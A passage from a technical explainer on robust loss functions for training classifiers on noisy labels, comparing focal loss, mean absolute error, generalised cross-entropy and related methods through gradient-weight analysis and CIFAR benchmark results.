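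The snapshot also compares the two losses at the same values of p, but training brings them to different values. For the hundred cat photographs with 40% symmetric noise, the pulls under cross-entropy cancel when "cat" has a probability of 0.6. Under focal loss with g = 2, they cancel at about 0.46, because the correctly labelled photographs lose weight sooner. "Cat" is still by far the most likely class. The forty mislabelled photographs then have 67% of the weight, compared with 61% under cross-entropy, a much smaller difference than the one between 3,000 to 1 and 19 to 1.

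Mukhoti and colleagues observed this lower confidence in networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels. With g set to 1, 2 or 3, networks were less confident in their correct predictions than with cross-entropy, and their confidence in wrong predictions rose less late in training. They also proved that focal loss is at least the divergence between label and prediction minus g times the prediction's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the classes, so minimising the loss favours less extreme predictions. These results make the small gaps in the table less surprising, although none of this was a test of memorisation.

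### The same probability means the same weight

Focal loss also has a more basic problem, shared by every loss of the form f(p). Suppose a network gives the label "horse" a probability of 0.05 both for a photograph of a horse in fog and for a mislabelled photograph of a cat. The loss gives both photographs the same weight, although the network can learn something useful only from the horse.

Hard examples can be the most useful ones. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* applies focal loss to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models for this task often rely on simple cues, and focal loss was meant to make them focus on examples that contradict those cues. The warning about noisy data is that focal loss also emphasises examples that are hard because their labels are wrong.

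The choice of f can do little about this. If ten of the sixty correctly labelled examples in the snapshot were rare ones at p = 0.05, they would join the forty mislabelled examples there and receive a fifth of the total weight at that probability, under cross-entropy, focal loss or any other f(p). A loss that ignored all fifty would stop the network learning the forty wrong labels, but also the ten correct ones.

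### The cost of not fitting rare examples

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that this harm can be large. In his model, each class is a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as horses in fog or horses seen from above, whose frequencies have a long tail. A training set of n examples will then contain exactly one example from many of these subpopulations. The learner cannot tell whether such an example comes from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all data, and will appear again in a test set of similar size, or from one so rare that it will probably never matter.

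Let τ be the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the training set. Feldman's result implies that

test error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong).

When the frequencies have a long tail, τ is on the order of 1/n. With τ = 1/n and n = 50,000, a model that gets 5,000 once-seen examples wrong has a test error at least ten percentage points above the best achievable. Without a long tail, τ can be much smaller, and fitting these examples then brings little benefit.

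Feldman concluded that a learner may need to memorise even outliers and wrong labels, because it cannot separate them from rare examples that are worth fitting. This seems most convincing when errors are few and fitting one affects only a small region of inputs. With 40% symmetric noise, most errors fall on ordinary photographs, and memorising them all reduces accuracy far too much, as Baygorrea and Gomes showed on MNIST. But a loss that gives less weight to all hard examples still loses the accuracy that, on Feldman's account, comes from fitting the rare ones.

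### Ignoring or reversing suspect examples

Han, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *SIGUA*, similarly distinguished desired from undesired memorisation. They argued that the two cannot be separated until the network has trained sufficiently, by which time it has often memorised many of the wrong labels.

One of their experiments measured how much it helps to know exactly which labels are wrong. They trained two networks on MNIST with 80% symmetric noise until both had memorised every label, then used the true labels to identify the mislabelled examples. Giving those examples zero weight for another 150 epochs raised test accuracy from 23% to 59% in a wide network and 41% in a deep one, but the networks forgot at most 5% of the wrong labels. Reversing the gradients of the mislabelled examples, at a thousandth of the normal strength, made both networks forget 99% of the wrong labels and reach 95%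 accuracy. Zero weight can keep a network from learning a wrong label, but it does little to remove one the network has already learned.

Pellegrino and colleagues studied two losses that apply these treatments without knowing the true labels. Piecewise-zero Loss is zero for p up to a cutoff c and equals cross-entropy above it, so its weight is 0 below the cutoff and 1 − p above. It belongs with the truncated losses. Blurry Loss reverses the idea of focal loss and multiplies cross-entropy by a power of p:

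f(p) = −p^g log p, which gives W(p) = p^g (1 − p)(1 + g log p).

Here W(p) is negative when p is below e^(−1/g), so training lowers the probability the network gives to the label. With g = 0.8, the setting that worked best on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, this happens below p = 0.29. In the original snapshot, the forty mislabelled examples push the network away from their labels with a total weight of 4.8, while the sixty correctly labelled ones pull it towards theirs with a total weight of 2.8. A correctly labelled image of a rare horse at p = 0.05 pushes the network away from its label as strongly as a mislabelled image at the same p.

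At the start of training, nearly every example looks mislabelled by this standard, since p is about 0.1 with ten classes. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore proposed starting with cross-entropy, and found that one epoch of it worked best before switching to Piecewise-zero Loss. Their gradient plots for Blurry Loss on CIFAR-100 showed that most correctly labelled examples had reversed gradients in the first epochs, but not for long.

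To find wrong labels, they used Confident Learning, which trains a network on four fifths of the data and flags labels in the remaining fifth to which the network gives a low probability. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, both new losses scored 0.91, well above cross-entropy and focal loss. However, generalised cross-entropy, an older blend of cross-entropy and absolute error, came within 0.003 of them, even though only the new losses had settings chosen for each dataset and noise rate.

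Label errors are harder to detect in a dataset with many classes and few errors. On CIFAR-100 with 10% noise, Piecewise-zero Loss had an F1 score of only 0.51, and focal loss was slightly better at 0.52. On MNIST at the same noise rate, both new losses scored at least 0.97. A score of 0.51 means that the method missed about half the errors or more, or that about half or more of the labels it flagged were correct. The score rose to 0.59 on a version of the test set from which people had removed the errors already present in CIFAR-100, so some apparent false alarms were real errors. Feldman's model would predict much of the remaining confusion, because a rare example held out of training has nothing similar left in the training set, and the network is therefore likely to give its label a low probability even if the label is correct.

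### Using more than the labelled probability

The rest of the prediction contains some extra information. The network may give the mislabelled cat a probability of 0.95 for "cat", but spread its prediction for the foggy horse over several animals. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2025), in *LiLAW*, multiply each example's loss by a weight that depends on p and on m, the largest probability in the prediction. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the weight is

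σ(αp − m) + σ(m − βp) + exp(−(δp − m)²/2).

The parameters α, δ and β relate to easy, moderate and hard examples respectively. They start at 10, 6 and 2, and a gradient step on a batch of validation data adjusts them after each training batch. The validation labels can be noisy too.

At the starting values, LiLAW's multiplier is 1.90 for the mislabelled cat (p = 0.05, m = 0.95) and 2.10 for a foggy horse with m = 0.3. The difference is small, and a rare horse that the network confidently takes for a deer would get the same multiplier as the cat. An easy example at p = 0.95 has a multiplier of 1.28, so LiLAW initially multiplies the loss of a suspected mislabelled example by more than that of an easy one.

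On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, LiLAW nevertheless raised a pretrained vision transformer's average accuracy over five random seeds from 46.3% to 75.7%. The standard deviation across seeds fell from 7.8 points to 1.0.

LiLAW's gain probably doesn't come from learning which labels were wrong. Moturu and colleagues also tried each of its three terms alone, in a run where the full method gained 18.5 points. The α term gives the mislabelled cat less weight than an easy example (0.39 against 1.00 at the starting value), while the β term gives it more (0.70 against 0.28). Each of these two terms alone gained 16.5 points. If opposite treatments of mislabelled examples help equally, most of the benefit must come from something else. The gain was also only 6.4 points when the planted errors depended on the individual image, where hard and mislabelled examples should be hardest to separate.

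An example's training history seems more informative than a single prediction. The Area Under the Margin method subtracts the largest other logit from the labelled class's logit and averages the difference over all of training. Pellegrino and colleagues used it on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and got F1 scores of 0.75 at 10% noise and 0.92 at 40%, compared with 0.50 and 0.71 using Confident Learning. The network was different and trained for 150 epochs instead of ten, which may account for part of the gap. Piecewise-zero Loss raised the score to 0.88 at 10% noise but lowered it to 0.89 at 40%.

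The training history helps because training on similar photographs with correct labels keeps moving the network's prediction for a mislabelled one away from its given label, which keeps its average margin low. A photograph of a rare horse has fewer similar photographs with conflicting labels, so the network can probably learn it sooner, even if both examples had the same p at some point during training.

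## Mean absolute error: resistant to wrong labels and slow to learn

Unlike focal loss, which emphasises hard examples, mean absolute error, f(p) = 1 − p, gives almost no weight to very hard ones. Like focal loss, it cannot distinguish a rare horse from a mislabelled cat at the same p, so both get little weight when p is low. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, recommended it for noisy data because of a theorem about the values of the loss. Later papers analysed its gradient instead and gave conflicting explanations of why it works.

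### The symmetric-loss theorem

The risk of a classifier h is its expected loss on a randomly drawn example. This risk is R(h) with correct labels and R_η(h) under symmetric noise at rate η. A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels of an input add up to a constant C. Ghosh and colleagues proved that if the loss is symmetric and η is below (K − 1)/K, any classifier that minimises R also minimises R_η.

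To prove this, take one input and let L be the loss for its correct label. The label stays correct with probability 1 − η. Each of the K − 1 wrong labels appears with probability η/(K − 1), and the losses for these labels add up to C − L. The expected loss is therefore (1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1). Averaging over inputs and collecting terms gives

R_η(h) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(h).

The first term is the same for every classifier, and the factor in front of R(h) is positive when η < (K − 1)/K. A classifier with lower clean risk therefore also has lower noisy risk, which proves the theorem. Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that clean and noisy risk rank any two classifiers in the same order, so the result applies to more than the best classifier.

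For absolute error with ten classes, C is 9. At 40% noise the formula becomes R_η = 0.4 + 0.56R, so a classifier with a clean risk of 0.1 has a noisy risk of about 0.46, and one with a clean risk of 0.5 has a noisy risk of about 0.68. The theorem holds up to a noise rate of 90%, where the correct label is only as common as each wrong one.

Ghosh and colleagues also covered two other kinds of noise, under stricter conditions:

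- **The noise rate varies between inputs, but the wrong labels still spread evenly.** If the best clean risk is ρ and the highest noise rate is η_max, the classifier that minimises the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)). With ten classes, ρ = 0.05 and η_max = 0.6, this limit is 0.15.
- **The noise is asymmetric.** The minimiser stays the same for absolute error if the best clean risk is zero and, within each true class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. They call the zero-risk condition restrictive.

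### What the theorem leaves out

Cross-entropy is not symmetric. For the hundred cat photographs with 40% noise, it is lowest when the network predicts 0.6 for "cat", whereas absolute error is lowest at a prediction of 1. But 0.6 still makes "cat" the most likely class, so a flexible enough network trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would also classify the cats correctly. The harm from wrong labels comes from memorising a finite training set, which the theorem does not address.

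The theorem averages over all the wrong labels that a photograph might have received, but a real training set contains one particular label for each photograph. Memorising those labels gives a lower absolute error on the training set than predicting the true classes. At 40% noise, a network that confidently predicts every true class has an average error of 0.4, while a network that memorises every label has an error of zero.

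Ghosh and colleagues proved a version for finite training sets, but it requires a family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Their bound on the extra error shrinks only as the training set grows relative to this dimension. With ten classes, label noise also loosens the bound by a factor of 1.8 at 40% noise and 9 at 80%. For networks that can fit random labels to the whole training set, the bound is probably too loose to explain anything.

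Ou and Zhang make the related objection that such theorems ignore how training approaches a minimum. Gradient descent on absolute error could end at a network that has memorised everything, so if absolute error resists memorisation in practice, the reason must lie in the path gradient descent takes.

In practice, absolute error often does resist the memorisation of wrong labels. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on MNIST, raising symmetric noise from zero to 60% cut test accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% under cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% under absolute error. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78% to 31% under cross-entropy and from 78% to 53% under absolute error. Patel and Sastry found similar resistance with another symmetric loss, robust log loss, which compares the labelled probability with the probabilities of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, it kept networks from switching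 to the wrong labels late in training, as they do under cross-entropy. At 20% and 40% noise, the networks' accuracy on the noisy training labels was lower than with clean labels by about the noise rate, as expected if they ignored the wrong labels.

### The profile of absolute error

The derivative of 1 − p is −1, so only the softmax factor remains:

W(p) = p(1 − p).

The weight is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It is p times the weight under cross-entropy, so an example at p = 0.5 has half its cross-entropy weight, and one at p = 0.01 has a hundredth.

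In the two-group snapshot, the mislabelled examples at p = 0.05 and the correctly labelled ones at p = 0.95 each have a weight of 0.0475, because the two probabilities are equally far from the peak. The totals are 1.9 and 2.85, so the forty mislabelled examples receive 40% of the weight, which is also their share of the examples. Under cross-entropy they receive 93%. If the network gave the wrong labels a probability of 0.01, their share of the weight would fall to 12% under absolute error and stay at 93% under cross-entropy.

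### Equal treatment or a preference for uncertain examples

Zhang and Sabuncu inferred from the gradient of absolute error with respect to p that it treats all examples equally, and they attributed its robustness to this. Wang, Hua and colleagues rejected that inference and concluded that absolute error is robust because it emphasises "uncertain" examples, those with p near 0.5. They argued that examples with a high p are mostly correct and already learned, and that those with a low p are increasingly likely to be mislabelled as the network improves.

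Wang, Hua and colleagues are right that mean absolute error weights examples unequally. An example at p = 0.5 has 25 times the weight of one at p = 0.01.

However, emphasis on uncertain examples is not enough to explain robustness. The squared loss (1 − p)² also gives its largest weight to moderately hard examples, at p = 1/3, yet the mislabelled examples in the snapshot receive 93% of its weight. It isn't necessary either. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, studied a loss that really does weight every example equally. Their multi-class unhinged loss is

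L = −(labelled logit) + (average of all K logits).

The unhinged loss has a gradient of −(1 − 1/K) at the labelled logit and 1/K at every other logit, whatever the network predicts. It is symmetric, and on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for absolute error and 69.7% for cross-entropy. The comparison is imperfect because the unhinged loss can fall without limit, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues divided the logits by the length of the logit vector, which made the weights at the original logits no longer exactly equal. Still, the unhinged loss was about as robust as absolute error, even though it does not favour uncertain examples at its own inputs, as absolute error does.

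Both losses are symmetric, which also constrains their gradients. The first term in the formula for R_η does not depend on the classifier, so its gradient is zero. The expected gradient under symmetric noise is therefore the clean gradient multiplied by 1 − ηK/(K − 1) at every point in training.

The cat photographs show what this means. Suppose the network cannot yet tell them apart, gives "cat" a probability q, and divides the rest evenly over the nine other classes. Under absolute error, each of the sixty correctly labelled photographs pulls the "cat" logit up by q(1 − q). Each mislabelled one pulls it down by q times the probability of its wrong label, (1 − q)/9. The net pull is

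60q(1 − q) − 40q(1 − q)/9 = 55.6q(1 − q).

A hundred correctly labelled photographs would pull by 100q(1 − q), so the noise slows learning by almost half but never reverses it. Under cross-entropy the pulls cancel at q = 0.6, and further change comes mainly from the features specific to each photograph. Under absolute error the common pull towards "cat" continues until q reaches 1.

The weighting that Wang, Hua and colleagues described then adds to this protection. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability of each wrong label falls from 0.1 to 0.044. The mislabelled photographs' share of the weight drops from 40% to 11% under absolute error, whereas under cross-entropy it rises from 40% to 61%. Once a network trained with absolute error has learned the common pattern, the gradient therefore does little to make it learn the exceptions.

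So their account describes absolute error better, but they credit the wrong feature of the profile for protecting the network. The low weight at small p matters more than the location of the peak. It slows memorisation but doesn't prevent it, because the weight of a mislabelled example never quite reaches zero. Ou and Zhang found that networks trained with absolute error do memorise wrong labels after long enough training.

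### Low memorisation at the cost of underfitting

Wang, Hua and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. They trained a 20-layer and a 56-layer residual network for 100,000 steps, or about 256 epochs. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Accuracy on the wrong labels measures memorisation.

| Network and loss | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels | Clean subset |
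|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layers, cross-entropy | 81.6 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 96.2 |
| 56 layers, absolute error | 67.0 | 66.9 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| 20 layers, cross-entropy | 81.2 | 67.0 | 34.3 | 93.3 |
| 20 layers, absolute error | 76.2 | 75.9 | 6.8 | 84.6 |

With 56 layers, absolute error cut memorisation from 75.0% to 8.1%. Some of that 8.1% is coincidence, because a network that misclassified 33% of images without memorising anything would still predict the wrong label given in training in about a ninth of those cases, or 3.7% of images. The remainder suggests a small amount of real memorisation.

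Yet final test accuracy rose by only 3.6 percentage points, because the network had learned just 74.3% of the correctly labelled training images. Cross-entropy reached 81.6% test accuracy at its best epoch, far better than absolute error, but the comparison unfairly favours cross-entropy because that epoch was chosen using test accuracy.

The larger network did worse under absolute error on both the clean subset and the test set. A lack of capacity can't explain that, because the same network learned 96.2% of the clean subset under cross-entropy.

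Underfitting also occurs without wrong labels, and depends strongly on the dataset. Four groups, including Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, trained networks on the original CIFAR labels with variants of gradient descent and obtained these test accuracies in per cent.

| Source | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, absolute error | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, absolute error |
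|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hua and colleagues | 92.2 | 89.0 | 70.0 | 8.2 |
| Ou and Zhang | 93.0 | 91.9 | 71.0 | 9.9 |
| Staats and colleagues | 91.3 | 84.9 | 75.9 | 6.8 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 93.5 | 88.8 | 77.3 | 16.7 |

Mean absolute error loses one to six points of accuracy on datasets with ten classes, but barely learns on those with a hundred. In Ou and Zhang's experiment, even its accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images was only 10.3%, compared with 99.97% for cross-entropy.

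Zhang and Sabuncu had more success training with mean absolute error on clean CIFAR-100 when they used Adam, but training was extremely slow. Accuracy peaked at 38.29% within 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after 7.

### Why more classes make it slower

When training starts, p is about 1/K, so the weight is about 1 − 1/K under cross-entropy and (1/K)(1 − 1/K) under absolute error, which is K times smaller. Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive the same ratio from the linear approximations of the two losses at equal logits.

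A simplified calculation shows how this delays learning. Suppose one example's margin, as Ou and Zhang define it, rises at a rate equal to W(p). The time it takes to get from p = 1/K to p = 1/2 is then

- log(K − 1) + 1 − 1/(K − 1) under cross-entropy;
- 2 log(K − 1) + (K − 1) − 1/(K − 1) under absolute error.

| Classes | Starting weight, cross-entropy | Starting weight, absolute error | Time to p = 1/2, cross-entropy | Time to p = 1/2, absolute error |
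|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |

The time grows with the logarithm of the number of classes under cross-entropy, and almost in proportion to the number of classes under absolute error. Real networks are more complicated because examples affect each other and many training schedules reduce the learning rate over time. Ou and Zhang argue that when a network is trained on CIFAR-100 with absolute error, the learning rate becomes too small before the margins have improved much.

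They also describe the start more precisely. If the initial logits are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected margin is approximately

−log(K − 1) − σ²/2 + (exp(σ²) − 1)/(2(K − 1)).

The first term comes from the number of competing classes. The second is there because the exponential magnifies high logits more than it shrinks low ones, which raises the competitors' sum. The third corrects for random variation in that sum and is negligible when there are many classes. With σ = 1, the expected margin is −2.6 for ten classes, −5.1 for a hundred and −7.4 for a thousand. At these margins p is 0.069, 0.0061 and 0.0006, so a typical example starts with less weight than one with p = 1/K.

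Ou and Zhang tested larger numbers of classes using subsets of WebVision, a collection of photographs with labels taken from the web. With 50 classes, absolute error reached 3.7% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 66.4%. With 200 and 400 classes, absolute error reached 0.50% and 0.25%, the same as random guessing, while cross-entropy reached about 70% on both.

An intervention by Staats and colleagues is stronger evidence than these correlations. They added a constant of 3 to the labelled logit during training on clean CIFAR-100, which moves the examples to a part of the profile where the weight is larger. Accuracy under absolute error rose from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above the accuracy under cross-entropy. Because the network and the number of classes stayed the same, the low starting weight can explain the poor learning under absolute error, while they cannot.

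But the number of classes doesn't determine the outcome alone. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two collections of Reuters news articles. Absolute error scored higher than cross-entropy on the collection with 46 classes (80.8% to 78.4%) but lower on the one with 50 (87.3% to 91.3%). Wang, Hua and colleagues found a large gap with only 14 classes on Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping websites, about 38% of them mislabelled. Absolute error scored 39.7% and cross-entropy 71.7%, although the network had been pretrained on another image dataset and training lasted only about two and a half epochs.

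Depth may account for part of the difference. A shallow network on word data can separate many classes with little change to its parameters, whereas a deep image network has to learn its features layer by layer from a weak signal. This is an inference, but it fits the result that a 56-layer network underfits more than a 20-layer one.

Wang, Hua and colleagues argued that absolute error underfits because its weights vary too little for informative examples to stand out. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weights have a variance of 0.09 under absolute error and 0.33 under cross-entropy. However, p is not spread evenly at the start of training, when the problem is worst. Ou and Zhang also object that absolute error underfits clean data, where there are no wrong labels for informative examples to stand out from. The low average weight is a more convincing explanation.

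### Adam, momentum and larger steps

If small weights are the problem, an optimiser that takes larger steps should help. Zhang and Sabuncu reached a peak of 38.29% with Adam, while others reached 7% to 17% on clean CIFAR-100 with gradient descent and momentum. But the networks and training lengths also differed, so the optimiser may not fully explain the gap.

Wang, Hua and colleagues compared optimisers using the 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. Absolute error scored 39.3% with plain stochastic gradient descent and 64.7% with momentum, both at a learning rate of 0.01. With Adam it scored between 41.4% and 68.2%, depending on the settings. Cross-entropy did better without momentum (64.3%) than with it (60.6%), and scored between 42.5% and 50.3% with Adam.

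This explanation is an inference. Momentum adds up recent gradients, which at the usual setting of 0.9 makes steps up to ten times as large when the gradients agree. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, so it partly cancels a weight that is small for all examples. It also adds a constant to the divisor, usually a small one, and the division has little effect if this constant is large. The lowest Adam result, 41.4%, was close to the result for plain gradient descent and came from the setting with the largest value of what is presumably this constant.

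But larger steps help only up to a point. In the main experiment, the same network with momentum and a starting learning rate of 0.1, ten times higher, reached 66.9%, only slightly more than 64.7%. Wang, Hua and colleagues also report that multiplying the weights by a constant did not fix the underfitting. This may be because the weight rises so much as p approaches 1/2, where it is 25 times the starting weight with a hundred classes and 250 times with a thousand. A learning rate high enough for the network to start learning the untrained examples is probably too high for those whose p is already near 1/2.

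### Convergence against robustness

Mean absolute error's low weight at small p keeps a network from memorising wrong labels, but it also slows learning from correctly labelled examples that the network has not learned yet. With a hundred classes, a correctly labelled photograph of a horse starts at p = 0.01 in an untrained network and has a weight of 0.0099, the same as a mislabelled photograph at that p. Any loss of the form f(p) that gives the horse photograph more weight at that point also gives more to the mislabelled one.

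The delay can also reinforce itself, because below p = 1/2 an example loses weight as its p falls. If the network learns most classes but by chance fails to learn one, photographs of that class may drop to a very low p and then have too little weight for the network to learn them, even with correct labels. That would help to explain why Ou and Zhang found that an unlucky starting point could greatly reduce accuracy, and would also explain why Zhang and Sabuncu's network levelled off far below what cross-entropy can achieve.

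Hu and Ma describe the search for losses that are both robust and easy to optimise as a response to this problem. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the symmetry condition, which it calls "overly strict". The unhinged loss is evidence against this explanation, because it satisfies the condition exactly and still learns well. In the experiments of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, it reached 74.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 16.7% for absolute error. With 40% symmetric noise, it reached 59.9%, compared with 7.3% for absolute error and 47.8% for cross-entropy. A symmetric loss can therefore learn quickly if its starting weight does not shrink with the number of classes.

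Among losses of the form f(p), however, absolute error is essentially the only symmetric one when there are three or more classes. A loss of this form that gives more weight to examples with small p than absolute error does is therefore not exactly symmetric, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

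## Blends of cross-entropy and absolute error

Several losses sit between cross-entropy and absolute error. They accept a weaker guarantee than the symmetric-loss theorem offers, in exchange for faster learning. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed the best-known blend, generalised cross-entropy:

f(p) = (1 − p^q)/q, with q above 0 and at most 1.

At q = 1 this is absolute error, 1 − p. As q approaches 0, p^q gets close to 1 + q log p, so the loss approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy. The derivative is −p^(q−1), and therefore

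W(p) = p^q (1 − p).

This weight is the cross-entropy weight, 1 − p, multiplied by p^q. It peaks where q(1 − p) = p, which gives p = q/(q + 1). As q rises from 0 (cross-entropy) to 1 (absolute error), the peak moves from p = 0 to p = 1/2. At q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most of their experiments, the peak is at about p = 0.41.

With a hundred classes, an example starts at p = 0.01, where its weight is 0.04 under the blend with q = 0.7, 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under absolute error. In the simplified calculation where the margin rises at the rate W(p), the example reaches p = 1/2 after 39 units of time under the blend, 5.6 under cross-entropy and 108 under absolute error. With a thousand classes, the blend takes 184 units, so a large number of classes still slows it down considerably.

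In the two-group snapshot, each mislabelled example has a weight of 0.117 and each correctly labelled one has a weight of 0.048. The group totals are 4.7 and 2.9, so the 40 mislabelled examples receive 62% of the weight, compared with 93% under cross-entropy and 40% under absolute error. If the network lowered p for the wrong labels to 0.01, their share would fall to 35%.

### The bound on the harm from noise

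Summed over all K labels, generalised cross-entropy is not constant, but it always lies between (K − K^(1−q))/q and (K − 1)/q. At q = 1 the two limits coincide, which is the symmetric case. Zhang and Sabuncu put these limits into the proof of the symmetric-loss theorem. Under symmetric noise at a rate η below (K − 1)/K, the classifier that minimises the noisy risk has a clean risk that exceeds the best possible by at most

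η(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ηK)).

With ten classes and q = 0.7, the loss on a single example can reach 1.43. The bound is 0.11 at 40% noise and 1.14 at 80% noise. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 1.14, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at 80% noise. Like the original theorem, it applies to expected losses, so it does not rule out memorising a finite training set.

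If the network cannot tell the hundred cat photographs apart, the expected loss is lowest when each class's probability is proportional to its share of the labels raised to the power 1/(1 − q). Cross-entropy has a power of 1, so with 40% symmetric noise the network stops at a probability of 0.6 for "cat". At q = 0.7 the power is 3.3, and the pulls from the correct and wrong labels cancel only when that probability reaches 0.998. The combined pull towards the correct class therefore lasts almost as long as under absolute error.

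This advantage depends on the type and amount of noise. At 60% symmetric noise, the pulls cancel when the correct label's predicted probability is 0.98. At 80%, they cancel at 0.62, because each wrong label is nearly half as common as the correct one. If all forty mislabelled photographs carry the label "dog", they cancel at 0.79. Generalised cross-entropy should therefore help most against moderate symmetric noise and least against asymmetric or extreme noise.

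### Results on CIFAR

Zhang and Sabuncu trained a ResNet-34 with each of four losses. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, with q = 0.7 for the blend. It omits absolute error on CIFAR-100 because accuracy there never exceeded 15.8%.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, absolute error | CIFAR-10, generalised | CIFAR-10, truncated | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, generalised | CIFAR-100, truncated |
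|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 87.0 | 83.7 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| 40% symmetric | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 48.2 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| 60% symmetric | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 37.4 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 80% symmetric | 53.8 | 38.6 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 18.1 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| 10% asymmetric | 90.7 | 82.6 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 68.9 |
| 20% asymmetric | 88.6 | 52.9 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 59.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
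| 30% asymmetric | 86.1 | 50.4 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| 40% asymmetric | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 47.7 |

An asymmetric noise rate of 40% makes 40% of all labels wrong on CIFAR-100, where the noise affects every class. On CIFAR-10 it makes only 20% wrong, because the noise relabels images from only five of the ten classes (truck to automobile, for instance).

Generalised cross-entropy did much better than cross-entropy under symmetric noise, but worse at 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest this is because the asymmetric noise swaps very similar classes, so the network may confidently predict the wrong label. That agrees with the cat calculation, where "dog" still has a probability of 0.21 even if the network learns nothing about individual photographs.

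These results come from the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, so the cross-entropy networks already benefit from early stopping. Cross-entropy had memorised most of the wrong labels in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, and generalised cross-entropy beat it by 23 points (83.3% against 60.3%) at 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, compared with 5 points here. The networks differ, but much of the benefit of generalised cross-entropy seems to come from not having to find the right epoch to stop training.

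Even that benefit has limits. Zhang and Sabuncu also trained a shallow network without data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the images) for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, and recorded accuracy at the last epoch. Generalised cross-entropy reached 64.8%, hardly above the 62.4% that an earlier paper reported for cross-entropy in the same setup, while absolute error reached 74.3%. Hu and Ma show that the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy on noisy CIFAR-100 rises quickly, then levels off or falls under several kinds of noise.

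A larger q delays the decline. With 20% noise, Zhang and Sabuncu saw no overfitting at q = 0.8, but higher noise rates required a larger q to avoid it. A larger q also slowed learning and lowered accuracy on clean data.

### Cutting the weight to zero

Truncated generalised cross-entropy removes the weight that generalised cross-entropy still gives the hardest examples. When p is below a threshold k, the loss is constant, so W(p) = 0. When p is above k, the weight is still p^q (1 − p). With k = 0.5, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used, the mislabelled examples in the snapshot receive no weight.

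As with Piecewise-zero Loss, nearly every example starts below the threshold, so training needs a warm-up. Zhang and Sabuncu trained on the full dataset with the ordinary blend for the first 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 80 on CIFAR-100.

After that, they repeated a pruning step every ten epochs:

1. Take the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy so far.
2. Compute p for every training example, including those left out earlier.
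3. Keep the examples with p of at least 0.5 and train on them until the next pruning.

Pruning minimises the same truncated loss by alternately choosing which examples to keep and updating the network's parameters. A pruned example can return if training on similar photographs raises its p above the threshold.

Truncation added less than one point under most symmetric noise, but 5.5 points at 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and 14 points in the shallow network without augmentation. It helped most where the ordinary blend had memorised the most wrong labels. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best validation epoch for pruning, which is a form of early stopping.

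If the warm-up is too short, pruning discards clean examples the network has not learned yet, and if it is too long, the network memorises wrong labels, which then pass the threshold.

### Symmetric cross-entropy and its floor

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that cross-entropy overfits wrong labels in easy classes while still underlearning hard classes. They added a second term, reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. The swap requires the logarithm of zero for every class other than the label, so they replaced it with a constant such as −4. With that constant, the term equals 4(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. This is a multiple of absolute error.

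Despite its name, the sum is not a symmetric loss. If q now stands for the share of absolute error in the mixture, its weight is

W(p) = (1 − q + qp)(1 − p).

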